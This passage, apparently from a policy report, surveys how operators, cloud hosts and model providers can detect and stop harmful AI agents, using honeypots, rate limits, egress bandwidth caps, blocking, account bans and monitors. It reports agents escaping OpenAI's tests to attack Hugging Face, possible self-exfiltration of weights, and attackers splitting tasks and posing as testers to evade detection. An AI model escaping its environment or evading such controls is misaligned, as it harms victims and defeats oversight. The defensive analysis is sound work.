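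This might work better for a water company than for a shop. A shop wants visits from strangers, so it can't turn away everyone without a credential. A water company's control systems should have few visitors, and the company could probably list every agent that needs access. It could then refuse the rest, or at least investigate them. The credential would also help if an attacker hijacked an approved agent, because the logs would show which one. But the credential is only as reliable as the check behind it, such as a cloud host's verification of its customer. It also would not stop an attacker who got in through a software flaw or with an employee's password.

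### Honeypots for agents

A honeypot is a decoy system that exists only to attract attackers. It has no real users, so nearly every visit is suspicious. This avoids much of the base-rate problem that makes harmful agents hard to pick out in ordinary traffic. Operators must instead distinguish AI agents from the scripts that constantly probe the internet.

In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, set up decoy servers to detect AI agents. The servers appeared to accept remote logins and returned text containing planted instructions. An ordinary script ignores such instructions, but a language model may follow them. A person might too, so Reworr and Volkov also measured how quickly each visitor answered, because a model usually responds faster than someone typing.

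In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight visitors that might have been AI agents. That is about one possible agent per million attempts, but the ratio is only a rough guide because one agent can make many attempts.

The result shows that the method can pick out a handful of candidates from millions of events, which no detector in the earlier sections comes close to. It is much weaker evidence of how common attacking agents are today, because the trial began in 2024, before the attack campaign that Anthropic discovered in 2025 and before models could complete long break-ins. Even then, the count could have been too low, since an agent that ignored the planted instructions would have looked like a script. Developers train their models to ignore such instructions, so the test may well miss more agents as models improve.

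An agent that picks its targets carefully may never visit a decoy on the open internet. Decoys inside a company's network could catch some of these agents. A few fake passwords among the secrets that agents read at OpenAI on 19 July might have exposed the agents as soon as they tried one, without anyone having to judge whether their traffic looked normal.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that governments and philanthropists pay for research on agent honeypots. They also suggest a cheaper option, which is for organisations that already run honeypots to start collecting data on agents. This seems the easiest of the 12 recommendations to carry out, because the decoys are already online.

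CDNs can also use decoys. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth leads unauthorised bots into an endless series of AI-generated pages, which wastes their time and computing power. Lee and Elmore describe further options due in late 2026, including one that feeds bots fake prices or stock levels. If Cloudflare mistook a customer's shopping agent for an unauthorised bot, the agent would pass the fake prices on to its owner, possibly without either of them detecting the error.

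### Sharing alerts

A honeypot or a log helps only its owner unless other companies learn what it recorded. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that industry groups or standards bodies write a common format for warnings about agents. Exact identifiers, like those that linked OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's, would probably be more useful in such a warning than a general description of the attack.

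ACE would collect such warnings from model providers, cloud hosts and other companies that agents depend on. It would look for connections between the warnings and help coordinate the response. Mittelsteadt and colleagues model it on the Global Signal Exchange, through which companies share signs of online fraud. They also suggest studying whether it could have its own sensors, as in CRISP, an American programme that collects network data from electricity companies. In May 2026 all of this was at an early stage, and the first recommendation was that governments and companies write a plan.

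The exchange seems most promising against attacks that use several companies' services. A model provider might notice a suspicious conversation, a cloud host might see unusual connections, and the victim might discover a stolen password. None of these proves much alone, but a shared account name or server address could link them. Agents that keep changing their methods may still reuse relays and storage accounts, as they did in July.

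Sharing alerts won't help if a company doesn't recognise its own evidence or prefers to keep it private. Even within OpenAI, early warnings didn't reach all of the company's leaders in time. An exchange would also need to accept reports from outsiders, because people like the German wiki's moderator are unlikely to be members.

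## How operators slow, redirect or block traffic

To act on a shared warning about an agent, network operators have seven main tools for slowing or stopping traffic. They developed most of these to counter traffic floods, infected computers and piracy. The table lists the tools roughly from mildest to most severe. The times are typical and vary between networks.

| Tool | Usual trigger | Time to take effect | Who else it affects |
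|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Traffic or requests above a set rate | Immediate | Others on the same connection, address or account |
| Quarantine of one subscriber | A report that a device is attacking others | Minutes | Everyone in the home or office |
| DNS blocking | A court order or a list of harmful domains | Seconds to a day | Users of anything else under the same name |
| Sinkhole | Evidence that an attacker uses a domain or address | Seconds to a day | Anyone with a legitimate reason to contact it |
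| FlowSpec filter | An attack with a recognisable source, target or port | Seconds to minutes | Other traffic that matches the rule |
| Blackholing | A flood that threatens the whole network | Seconds to minutes | Everyone who uses the address |
| Refusing to connect to a network | Complaints that the network keeps ignoring | Minutes | All of that network's customers |

Milder measures, such as slowing traffic, are more suitable when the evidence of misbehavior is weak. If a detector flagged 130 harmless agents for each harmful one, slowing all of them for an hour would be a nuisance, but disconnecting them could interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

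### The token bucket

Throttling means limiting how fast traffic or requests may pass, without blocking them. A common method is the token bucket. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, describes an imaginary bucket that gains tokens at a steady rate r and holds at most b of them. Each packet uses one token, or one per byte if the operator wants to account for packet size. A sender that has been quiet can send a short burst at full speed, but only until its saved tokens run out.

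Suppose the bucket holds four tokens, gains one every 3 milliseconds, and a packet arrives every millisecond:

| Arrival time (ms) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens before | 4 | 3⅓ | 2⅔ | 2 | 1⅓ | ⅔ |
| Tokens after | 3 | 2⅓ | 1⅔ | 1 | ⅓ | ⅔ |

The sixth packet arrives when there is only two-thirds of a token. The router can hold the packet for another millisecond, which engineers call shaping, or drop it, which they call policing. It can also mark the packet so that a busy router further along drops it before other packets.

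The sender can't beat the limit by timing its packets differently. The bucket starts with at most b tokens and gains at most rt tokens in time t, and everything the sender transmits uses up tokens. Therefore:

data sent in time t ≤ b + rt

A limit works best close to the sender. Packets sent at an even pace can bunch up on a busy link, so a limit further along may penalize the sender for congestion it didn't cause. A limit at the receiving end can discard packets from a flood, but only after they have filled the link leading there. Software for setting a limit is easy to get. *Token Bucket Filter*, a Linux manual page, documents a limiter that administrators can configure with Linux's own traffic-control command.

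### Why bandwidth limits barely slow an agent

Agents don't need much bandwidth. In the tests that Bouazizi analysed, an agent sent and received a total of about 530 kilobytes to act on a 144-byte instruction. At 1 megabit a second, which is too slow for high-definition video, transferring that much data would take about four seconds. At 64 kilobits a second it would take just over a minute, but the connection would be close to useless for everyone else in the household.

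An agent that already runs inside a victim's network needs little bandwidth, because only commands and results have to cross the connection. A 144-byte command takes about a fiftieth of a second to send at 64 kilobits a second. Stolen passwords are small too, so a bandwidth limit would do little to stop an agent from sending them out.

### Copying a model

Copying a large language model takes far more bandwidth. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, can fill a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits:

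| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days |

A good security team should notice a transfer that runs for nine days, although OpenAI took more than three weeks to get from its first network alert to an explanation in July 2026.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" that the company had introduced to limit outgoing traffic from the secure systems that hold its model weights. Anthropic expects the limits to become low enough that a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would still find it very difficult to copy the weights before someone noticed. It calls the measure experimental. It says that setting the limits also forced it to work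 out how data leaves its systems, and that it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. The report doesn't give the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

The same limits could stop a model from copying itself. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that they would make it harder for its model Claude Opus 4.6 to send out its own weights. They would also make an attempt easier to catch, partly because employees monitor jobs that use an unusual amount of outgoing bandwidth.

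A limit on outgoing traffic has to cover the combined total from all the protected systems, because N machines that each keep to the same rate and burst limits can together send N times as much as one. A hundred machines limited to 10 megabits a second each could move a terabyte in a little over two hours. A thief could also shrink the weights by storing them less precisely. A one-terabyte copy cut to a quarter of its size would take just over two days to send at 10 megabits a second.

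Low limits can interfere with ordinary work, but a second token bucket can help. One bucket could cap the peak rate at 1 gigabit a second, and the other could allow an average of 10 megabits a second with bursts of up to 10 gigabytes. An employee could then send a 10-gigabyte file in 80 seconds, but a terabyte would still take about nine days.

Only the companies that store the weights can easily apply such a limit, because a terabyte of encrypted data doesn't stand out on a transit carrier's link. The limits also do nothing about models that anyone can download.

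### Limits on requests

Limiting requests can slow an agent much more, because most of its steps involve a request to its model or to another system. The token bucket works here too, with one token per request. If an agent may make 10 requests at once and one more each minute, it can make at most 70 in the first hour, however fast its connection is.

The effect of a rate limit depends heavily on whom it covers. If a single limit of one action a minute had applied to all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, their 17,613 recorded actions would have taken 12 days instead of four and a half. If each of the roughly 700 agents had instead had its own limit of one action a minute, they could have split the work evenly and finished in under half an hour. The limit would therefore have to apply to the customer or developer behind the agents, whom a website often can't identify from an IP address.

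A model provider can count requests by account, and a CDN can count them by visitor. An access provider can't count them reliably, because one encrypted connection may carry many requests. It could limit new connections instead, which would slow a port scan but hardly affect an agent that keeps one connection open.

Some websites could set a strict limit without disrupting many users. On the German wiki, a sitewide limit of 50 edits a day would have inconvenienced almost nobody and cut the agents' busiest week from around 13,000 edits to 350. A busy shop would find it harder to choose a limit, because its customers' requests also rise sharply during a sale. An agent can also fit more work into each step, for example by writing a script that performs a hundred actions and running it with one command.

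### Quarantine of one subscriber

An access provider can quarantine a customer whose device is attacking others. It typically receives a complaint with an IP address and a time, looks up which customer had the address then, and moves that customer's connection to a restricted part of its network. Customers who try to browse the web then see a page that explains the problem, and they can reach only a short list of sites, such as those that offer security updates. Providers developed this method for infected computers.

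Quarantine can stop an agent even if the internet provider can't tell the agent's traffic from other traffic on the connection. A hosted-model agent on a laptop would stall because its model provider wouldn't be on the list of allowed sites. A self-hosted agent might keep running, but it couldn't use that connection to attack anyone outside the home. If the agent runs on a rented computer, though, quarantining its owner's connection cuts off only the owner.

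Cutting off a connection also cuts off everyone else who uses it, including people who work from home. *Blocking and Filtering Considerations* (Barnes, 2016) points out that it can be hard to know when to restore access, because an operator may have no clear sign that the owner of a compromised machine has fixed it. An agent's owner could say that the agent was off, and the access provider would have no good way to check.

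### DNS blocking and sinkholes

An access provider or cloud host can set its DNS server to withhold the real addresses of certain domain names. The server might reply that the name doesn't exist, or return the address of a warning page. A new block takes effect on the server quickly, but computers that have recently looked up the name may keep the old answer for anything from a minute to a day.

DNS blocks are easy to get around. A customer can switch to another DNS server, and a program that already knows the address doesn't need to look it up. The agents that broke into Hugging Face already used encrypted DNS for some of their lookups. Barnes cites research that found blocking The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, had no lasting effect on how many people downloaded illegally. The effects of such measures typically faded after about six months as people found ways around them. An agent might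 need only minutes, since it can read an error message and try something else.

A DNS block also covers everything under a domain name. It couldn't have blocked the dataset through which the July agents sent commands without blocking everything else at Hugging Face's domain.

A sinkhole is a server that defenders run to receive traffic redirected from an attacker's server. The company that manages the attacker's domain, or an operator with its own DNS server, changes the domain's address to that of the sinkhole. Compromised machines then contact the sinkhole, and the defenders record the machines' addresses and can warn their access providers. Operators can also redirect traffic without DNS. IETF's *Configuring BGP to Block Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2004) describes how to use BGP and tunnels to send traffic to a sinkhole router for analysis.

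How much defenders learn depends on how they redirected the traffic. If they control the domain, they can obtain a valid certificate for it and may be able to read what the machines send. If an access provider has only changed its own DNS answers, the sinkhole has no valid certificate and a well-written program will end the connection, though the defenders still learn the machine's address.

Sinkholes work well against botnets whose machines all look up a domain that only the attacker uses. They would have been much less useful in July 2026, because a sinkhole for the agents' command channel would also have received every other Hugging Face user's traffic.

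### FlowSpec filters

Operators can use FlowSpec to send filtering rules to routers through BGP. *Dissemination of Flow Specification Rules* (Loibl, Hares and colleagues, 2020) defines 12 properties that a rule can check, including addresses, ports, protocol and packet length. The router can slow, redirect or mark packets that match every property in a rule. A rate limit of zero discards all matching traffic.

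Suppose an agent on a rented computer is guessing passwords for a shop's remote login service. The shop's network could send its carrier this rule:

- **Source:** the rented computer's address
- **Destination:** the shop's server
- **Destination port:** 22, the usual port for one common kind of remote login
- **Maximum rate:** 0

The shop's customers could still visit its website, but the agent could keep attacking everyone else. By default, a router accepts a FlowSpec rule from a neighbouring network only if that network also provides the best route to the destination. Loibl and colleagues reason that the neighbour could discard this traffic anyway, so the carrier gains nothing by delivering it. The check stops companies from using FlowSpec to cut each other off, but it also means victims can normally protect only themselves. To contain the agent, its cloud host or another operator on its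 path would have to add a broader rule to its own routers.

Some operators let automatic detectors create FlowSpec rules. Loibl and colleagues warn them to make sure the detectors are correct and the routers can handle the rules. Since harmful agents are probably rare, most rules from a detector like those in the ANT test would affect harmless agents. FlowSpec also can't match traffic by account, web page or the content of an encrypted request.

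### Blackholing

Blackholing discards all traffic to or from an address at the router. It is less precise than FlowSpec, but it can cope with larger attacks. Kumari and McPherson (2009), in *Remote Triggered Black Hole Filtering with Unicast Reverse Path Forwarding (uRPF)*, explain that most routers can forward packets much faster than they can filter them, and can hold many more routes than filters. Blackholing takes advantage of this by turning the block into a route:

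1. **Preparation.** The operator gives the routers at the edge of its network a route that leads nowhere.
2. **Trigger.** When an attack starts, a control router announces the target's address through BGP with a special tag.
3. **Discarding.** The edge routers recognise the tag, assign the address to the route that leads nowhere, and drop every packet sent to it.

A network can also ask its neighbours to discard traffic bound for a particular address. *BLACKHOLE Community* (King, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) defines a common tag for such requests, which usually cover a single address. Each neighbour decides whether to comply, and has to check that the network making the request is entitled to announce the address. Without this check, an attacker could use the tag to take someone else's site offline.

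Blackholing the target of a flood protects other customers on the same links, but it takes the target offline, which is probably what the attacker wanted. Against an agent, blackholing the source would usually make more sense. Routers then look up each packet's source address and drop the packet if that address leads to a discard route. This blocks the address from everything beyond those routers, not just from the victim, so it could contain an agent with its own address. If the agent shared the address, everyone else using it would lose access too.

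Kumari and McPherson advise operators not to accept requests for source blackholing from customers or other networks. Each network would therefore have to decide for itself whether to block the agent, and the agent might evade all of these blocks by changing its address.

### Refusing to connect to a network

An operator can also stop exchanging traffic with an entire network by closing its BGP session with that network or ignoring every route that leads there. Traffic stops using that connection within minutes, but routers then use BGP to find another path, so the network usually remains reachable until nearly all of its carriers refuse to connect to it.

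This affects all of the network's customers, whether or not they did anything wrong. It could be a reasonable response to a small hosting company that knowingly serves attackers and ignores complaints. It would make no sense for the German wiki incident, in which nearly all of the agents' edits came from Microsoft Azure.

### Spain's football blocks

Spain is a well-measured example of how address blocking affects bystanders. In December 2024, a Barcelona court ordered access providers to block IP addresses that carried illegal streams of La Liga, the country's top football league. The blocks began in February 2025 and were still going on when the 2026/27 season began. Coinerella's *First, You Got To Get Mad*, a personal blog post, reports that the ruling lists 123 addresses but lets the applicants add "successor" addresses at their discretion. The league's president says providers now block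 up to 3,000.

OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* covers January to June 2026. OONI, a nonprofit that measures internet censorship, relies on volunteers who run tests from their own connections. Its main test counted an IP address as blocked if more than 90% of connection attempts from a Spanish network in a given hour failed, while fewer than 1% failed from a comparison point in Germany. OONI then checked which of 9.2 million popular domains pointed to the blocked addresses.

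During most matches, blocking just 4 to 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 domains. Over the whole period, the blocks affected 554,507 domains at some point, or about 6% of those that OONI checked. The damage depended heavily on how hosting companies assign addresses:

| Company | Blocked addresses | Affected domains | Domains per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, main network | 2,218 | 501,305 | 226 |
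| Squarespace | 1 | 18,592 | 18,592 |
| Amazon, main network | 4,286 | 11,647 | 2.7 |

Amazon's figure is low because Amazon often gives customers their own addresses. The affected sites included those of Amnesty International groups and the Australian Senate. The blocks also covered Amazon's S3 storage service and a registry for Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud computers, so they could have broken software unrelated to football.

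A domain counts as "affected" here if it pointed to at least one blocked address, even if nobody in Spain tried to visit the site or it was still reachable through another address. OONI also used DNS records from May to estimate the effects of earlier blocks. But its volunteers tested only some of the addresses that Spanish providers might have blocked, so OONI believes the true impact was probably larger.

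Site owners had little recourse. According to Insider Sport (2026), Vodafone told one of them in February 2026 that there was "no effective, guaranteed or mandatory mechanism" to prevent collateral damage. It added that it was complying with the court's ruling. Cloudflare has challenged the system in court, according to TechRadar's *La Liga's war on piracy is breaking the internet in Spain*.

OONI cites a 2023 discussion paper from the EU's intellectual property office that recommended excluding addresses known to belong to shared hosting from such blocks, and blocking only during the live event. Spanish providers mostly blocked only during matches, but they did block shared addresses. An agent's attack has no scheduled end, so an operator wouldn't know in advance when to lift a block.

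Blocks that stay in place can harm unrelated sites. Italy's anti-piracy system, Piracy Shield, blocks addresses almost indefinitely, although hosting companies often reassign old addresses to new customers. Prado reports that in June 2025 the system was blocking 10,918 addresses and 18,849 domains, and researchers measured collateral damage on 6,712 domains.

### Agents on shared services

Address blocking works best when an agent has an address to itself, as it might on a rented Amazon computer. But agents often rely on services that many other people use, even when they aren't trying to hide. Blocking a model provider's addresses would stop a misbehaving agent that relies on the provider's hosted model, but it would also stop the agents of all the provider's other customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used file-sharing and text-sharing sites, so blocking their channels would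 have meant blocking those sites for everyone on the network.

An agent that loses one such service can switch to another with almost no effort, while each new block affects another group of bystanders. Spain's list grew in much the same way. Barnes notes that narrower filters cause less collateral damage but tend to be more complex or easier to evade, and encryption hides much of what a narrower filter would need to check. The company that runs the shared service can avoid this problem by deleting one dataset or closing one account without affecting its other customers.

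## Where cloud hosts and model providers can stop an agent

Cloud hosts and model providers can act against a single account because they know which customer it belongs to. They also supply something the agent needs to run. A cloud host owns the machine, so it can freeze the agent's programs, copy the disk or switch the machine off. A model provider can halt an agent that uses its hosted model by withholding the model's next reply. A carrier, by contrast, can only refuse to pass on packets, and the agent may find another route.

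### A cloud host's response, step by step

Suppose the agent guessing passwords at the shop runs on a rented computer, and the shop complains to the cloud host. Procedures differ between companies, but a careful response has about six steps:

1. **Read the abuse report.** The shop sends the attacking IP address, the exact time and some lines from its logs.
2. **Find the tenant.** The host looks up which customer's machine had the address at that moment. If several machines share an outgoing address, it also needs the port number. Flow records can confirm that the machine contacted the shop.
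3. **Cut egress.** The host blocks the machine's outgoing traffic with a virtual firewall. On some clouds a new rule doesn't end connections that are already open, so the host may have to close those separately.
4. **Preserve a copy.** The host copies the disk, and the memory if it can. Switching the machine off first would erase the memory, which may contain the agent's latest instructions. The copy may also contain the key that the agent uses to reach its model, which would show which model provider to warn.
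5. **Revoke credentials.** The agent may have copied the account's access keys to another machine. Those keys keep working after the first machine is gone, and the agent could use them to start new ones.
6. **Suspend the account.** This stops everything the customer runs, including any websites and databases that have nothing to do with the agent.

The host can undo the third step in seconds, so it can reasonably take that step on much weaker evidence than it would need for the sixth. If the customer is also a victim, as Modal's customer was in July 2026, the host can isolate the one machine and phone the customer.

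Abuse reports may be too slow to stop agents. CyberInsider reports that one criminal used a team of agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours. A host that reads its complaints the next morning would be too late to prevent the launch.

The host may get earlier signals from its own business records. Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* describes an intruder who used a leaked access token to enter a company's cloud account in April 2026. The intruder installed agent programs and requested a larger allowance of high-performance hardware. Companies that manage cloud services may notice such requests, or the rising bill, before the customer does. The host has to approve a larger allowance, so it could check with the customer then.

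### GTG-1002 and account bans

A model provider starts with the conversation instead of an IP address. The best-documented example is the 2025 campaign against about thirty organisations by a group that Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's response went roughly like this:

1. **Detection.** Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025.
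2. **Investigation.** Its staff spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, with Claude's help in analysing the data.
3. **Bans.** They banned accounts as they identified them, without waiting for the investigation to end.
4. **Warnings.** They notified affected organisations and the authorities.
5. **Repairs.** Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building prototypes of earlier warning systems.

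Detection was difficult even though Anthropic could read the requests. The attackers said they worked for security companies and were doing defensive tests. Their software also split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a system or checking a password, each of which looked legitimate alone. A model provider therefore struggles, as a carrier does, to tell an intruder from a hired tester. But the provider can look at everything an account has done, and Anthropic reports that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained.

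The traffic was also unusual. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Claude received far more data than it wrote, because it was sorting stolen information rather than explaining things to a person. Anthropic cites these patterns as evidence that the AI was working largely alone, but does not say they triggered the first alarm.

In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human operator for 5 to 20 minutes. An account that Anthropic found only on the tenth day could in theory have finished 40 six-hour jobs by then. But Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign started, so outsiders can't calculate how long it went unnoticed.

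A ban stops the agent's loop but doesn't remove what the agent has left behind. In the database example, Claude created a hidden user account that the attackers could use to get back in. Anthropic also found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams, which could carry on without Claude. The warnings to victims may therefore have mattered as much as the bans. Anthropic could see only how the attackers used Claude, so it couldn't rule out that they also used other models.

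Still, a ban by a model provider can hurt an attacker more than the loss of a server. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose agents registered domains, set up hosting and rebuilt malware whenever a security product detected it. If a cloud host closed one of the group's servers, the agents could set up another. If the model provider banned the group, it would have to do this work by hand or move its system to a different model.

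### LAMEHUG

An attack can depend heavily on a hosted language model. The malware LAMEHUG, for example, fetched its commands from one. *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), an alert from Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, describes emails that government bodies received in July 2025, which appeared to come from a ministry and had LAMEHUG attached.

When someone opened the attachment, the LAMEHUG program sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available Chinese model, through a service run by Hugging Face. The model returned Windows commands for collecting details about the computer and copying documents into one folder. LAMEHUG ran the commands and uploaded the results. It is barely an agent, because its instructions were fixed and it didn't use the model to decide what to do next.

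Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls the same malware PROMPTSTEAL and says it was the first that Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. It probably used stolen API tokens, which are secret strings that identify the account making a request. If Hugging Face had revoked the tokens, LAMEHUG would have lost access to the model and had no commands to run and no documents to upload. The attackers would have kept any files already stolen.

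Such tokens, also called API keys, can help defenders find malware. *LABScon25 Replay* (Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro) describes a search through a year of files on VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (Paganini, 2025) notes that most were harmless programs whose developers had leaked a key. A model provider could still revoke all of its own exposed keys, which would protect careless customers and disable some malware.

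Cutting off access to a model works best against attackers who didn't plan for it. The attackers behind LAMEHUG could have stored ready-made commands in the program or run Qwen on their own server. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that uses Google's Gemini model and can receive new keys while it runs. If Google revokes one key, the attackers can send another over the command channel. A network operator could prevent this by blocking the channel at the same time, so the two measures would work better together than either would alone.

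### OpenAI's plans for automatic shutdown

OpenAI was slow to stop its own agents in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's monitors for models' written reasoning weren't running on the tests from which the agents escaped. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful behaviour. For Astra-class models, the rule covers all tool use.

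Alerts now go automatically to researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

The 30-minute rule makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. On 19 July, it might have cut the delay between the alert and the first shutdowns from five and a half hours to half an hour. It might not have helped on 27 June, because responders quickly found an innocent explanation for the port sweep and could have dismissed the alarm within 30 minutes.

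Half an hour also gives agents time to do damage. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, they would carry out about 80 actions in that time, and at its pace on the busiest day, about 160. An automatic shutdown could act in seconds, but only if the monitor detects the attack. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic's monitoring was tested on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, with ten trials each. It caught eight of them every time and never caught 20.

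False alarms matter less in a developer's own tests, where an unnecessary pause wastes time and computing power. In a product, a pause might interrupt a customer's agent halfway through moving a company's database. Automatic shutdown therefore seems easier to justify for tests than for products, at least until monitors become more accurate.

Stopping the agents may also leave their programs running elsewhere. The script that the July agents installed at Hugging Face could have kept checking for commands after OpenAI shut down every agent. Someone with control over those machines would still have had to remove it. Axios also describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an agent needs for its task. Blocking credentials could stop some leftover programs too, but presumably not ones that use stolen credentials the product doesn't know about.

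### Stolen and pooled accounts

The name on an account helps less when someone other than the owner is using it. In its 2026 misuse report, Anthropic describes criminals who stole AI keys from a victim's software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A sudden change in how the account is used could reveal the theft. The provider can then revoke the key without closing the account, but the owner's programs that rely on the key may stop working until someone replaces it.

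Demand for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials is growing. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that underground prices for them more than doubled in 2026. This might partly reflect better enforcement by model providers, since attackers have more reason to buy stolen accounts when they can't easily open their own.

Some attackers open their own accounts in large numbers. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a suspected Chinese group trying to use a script that registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. Its developers say it can also get past the tests and text-message checks meant to block automated sign-ups. Another group used relay software to combine Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts into one pool. When a provider bans one account, the relay can send the next request through another.

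Resellers create a similar problem. If a company buys access to a model and sells it on, the provider may see many users' requests under one account. Banning the account would cut off every user, and the misbehaving one could move to another reseller. The provider could instead require the reseller to identify and remove the user, but this works only if the reseller keeps records and wants to help.

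Google suggests that providers examine network data associated with these relays. A group of supposedly unrelated accounts that always connect from the same few servers would be suspicious, although the accounts of a company's employees can also show this pattern. A little metadata is more useful to a model provider than to a carrier, because the provider can combine it with payment records and conversations.

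Some attackers also split their work between providers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an attack on Mexican government bodies and water utilities, discovered in February 2026. It used both Claude and OpenAI's models, so neither company could have read the work done with the other's models.

### Customer verification

Cloud hosts could make false names harder to use by checking customers before renting them computers. The most detailed recent advice is in *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote with eight partner agencies; together they represent six countries. It recommends that internet providers collect proof of identity, bank details and company records. A provider can ask for a payment of one cent to test a bank account. It can also make the customer send it a code, because some criminals use email addresses and phone numbers that can receive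 messages but not send them.

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud hosts to verify the identities of foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when President Biden left office a year later. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order that called for the reports on AI training, but not the 2021 order that called for the identity checks. In November 2025, CISA and its partners still presented customer checks as a recommendation.

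The rule would have done little to stop most of the attacks described here. A stolen account belongs to someone who has already passed the checks, and the July agents used a legitimate customer's application. The checks would also have applied to companies that rent out computers, but not to every company that sells access to a model. Underground sellers also advertise AI-generated images for getting past identity checks, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group.

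Customer verification probably helps most after a suspension. If opening a new account requires a fresh identity and a working bank account, an attacker can't replace a banned account in minutes. But honest customers have to hand over more personal data, and small hosts have to pay for the checks. A host could reduce both burdens by asking for more proof only when a new customer wants many machines or expensive hardware.

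### Bulletproof hosts

Customer checks don't help if the host wants criminals as customers. Bulletproof hosts knowingly rent infrastructure to criminals and don't respond in good faith to victims or courts. Some demand so much paperwork for each complaint that they rarely have to act. An agent on such a host could keep attacking the shop no matter how many abuse reports the shop sent.

CISA warns that blocking a bulletproof host's whole network often fails. Bulletproof hosts increasingly resell computers that they have leased or stolen from ordinary companies, so their machines may be a small part of a network full of legitimate customers. They can also get a new network number within two to five business days and move their addresses to it. A filter based on the old number then blocks either nothing or whoever uses that number next.

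CISA and its partners recommend keeping a list of addresses that are very likely malicious and reviewing it regularly to remove any that have passed to legitimate users. For each entry, operators should decide whether to block one address, a range or a network, record their reasons, and answer complaints from people they have blocked by mistake. This procedure is more careful than the one used for Spain's football blocks.

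The agencies also suggest that internet providers agree on a common code of conduct. Providers could block a bad host's malicious address ranges for a set period, such as 90 days, then ask the host or its upstream carrier to confirm that the abusive customers are gone. If nothing has changed, they would renew the block. Providers could write the code into their contracts for exchanging traffic, so a carrier that kept serving such hosts would risk its own connections. Carriers have occasionally gone further and disconnected an entire host, as they did with McColo in 2008.

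CISA and its partners hope to push criminals towards legitimate hosts that answer complaints. Moving misbehaving agents to such hosts would help even if the number of attacks stayed the same, because a cooperative host could cut off an agent's outbound traffic and preserve the evidence.

### Self-hosted agents

The experimental ransomware PromptLock, which Paganini also describes, runs OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss:20b model locally, so it has no API key for a provider to revoke. OpenAI can't switch off copies of the model that other people have downloaded.

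A cloud host may still be able to stop an agent when the model's provider can't monitor it. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* reports that a suspected Chinese group installed an open model inside cloud systems it had already broken into. SiliconANGLE adds that this kept the group's prompts away from the companies that monitor commercial models. But the model was running on rented machines, which the cloud host could have isolated. The customer renting them might have noticed a program that its staff hadn't installed. The host would have had more difficulty recognising the program as suspicious, because running an AI model is now an ordinary use of a cloud computer.

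A cloud host can't switch off an agent that runs on its owner's hardware. Axios describes a more drastic remedy that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024. Advanced AI chips would work only with a valid licence, so an authority could disable them remotely. The countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate to build the mechanism into every chip, and engineers would have to make it tamper-resistant. Even then, it wouldn't affect chips already in use or small models that run on ordinary computers.

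The table shows which company is best placed to stop an agent in each of the three cases from the first section. The self-hosted case has two rows because the answer depends on who owns the hardware.

| Case | Best placed to stop it | First action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person misuses a hosted-model agent | Model provider | Revoke the key or ban the account | The attacker switches to another account or model |
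| A developer's own agent leaves its permitted environment | The developer | Stop the run and revoke the agent's credentials | Staff may explain the alert away; scripts may keep running elsewhere |
| Self-hosted agent on a rented or hijacked computer | Cloud host | Cut the machine's egress | The host may notice too late, or be bulletproof |
| Self-hosted agent on its owner's hardware | Access provider, or the target's CDN | Quarantine the connection, or block requests to the target | The agent keeps running and may find another connection |

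## What botnet takedowns show

The attacker behind a botnet uses a few servers to command thousands or millions of infected devices, for example to send spam or flood a website with traffic. The devices' owners usually keep using them without noticing.

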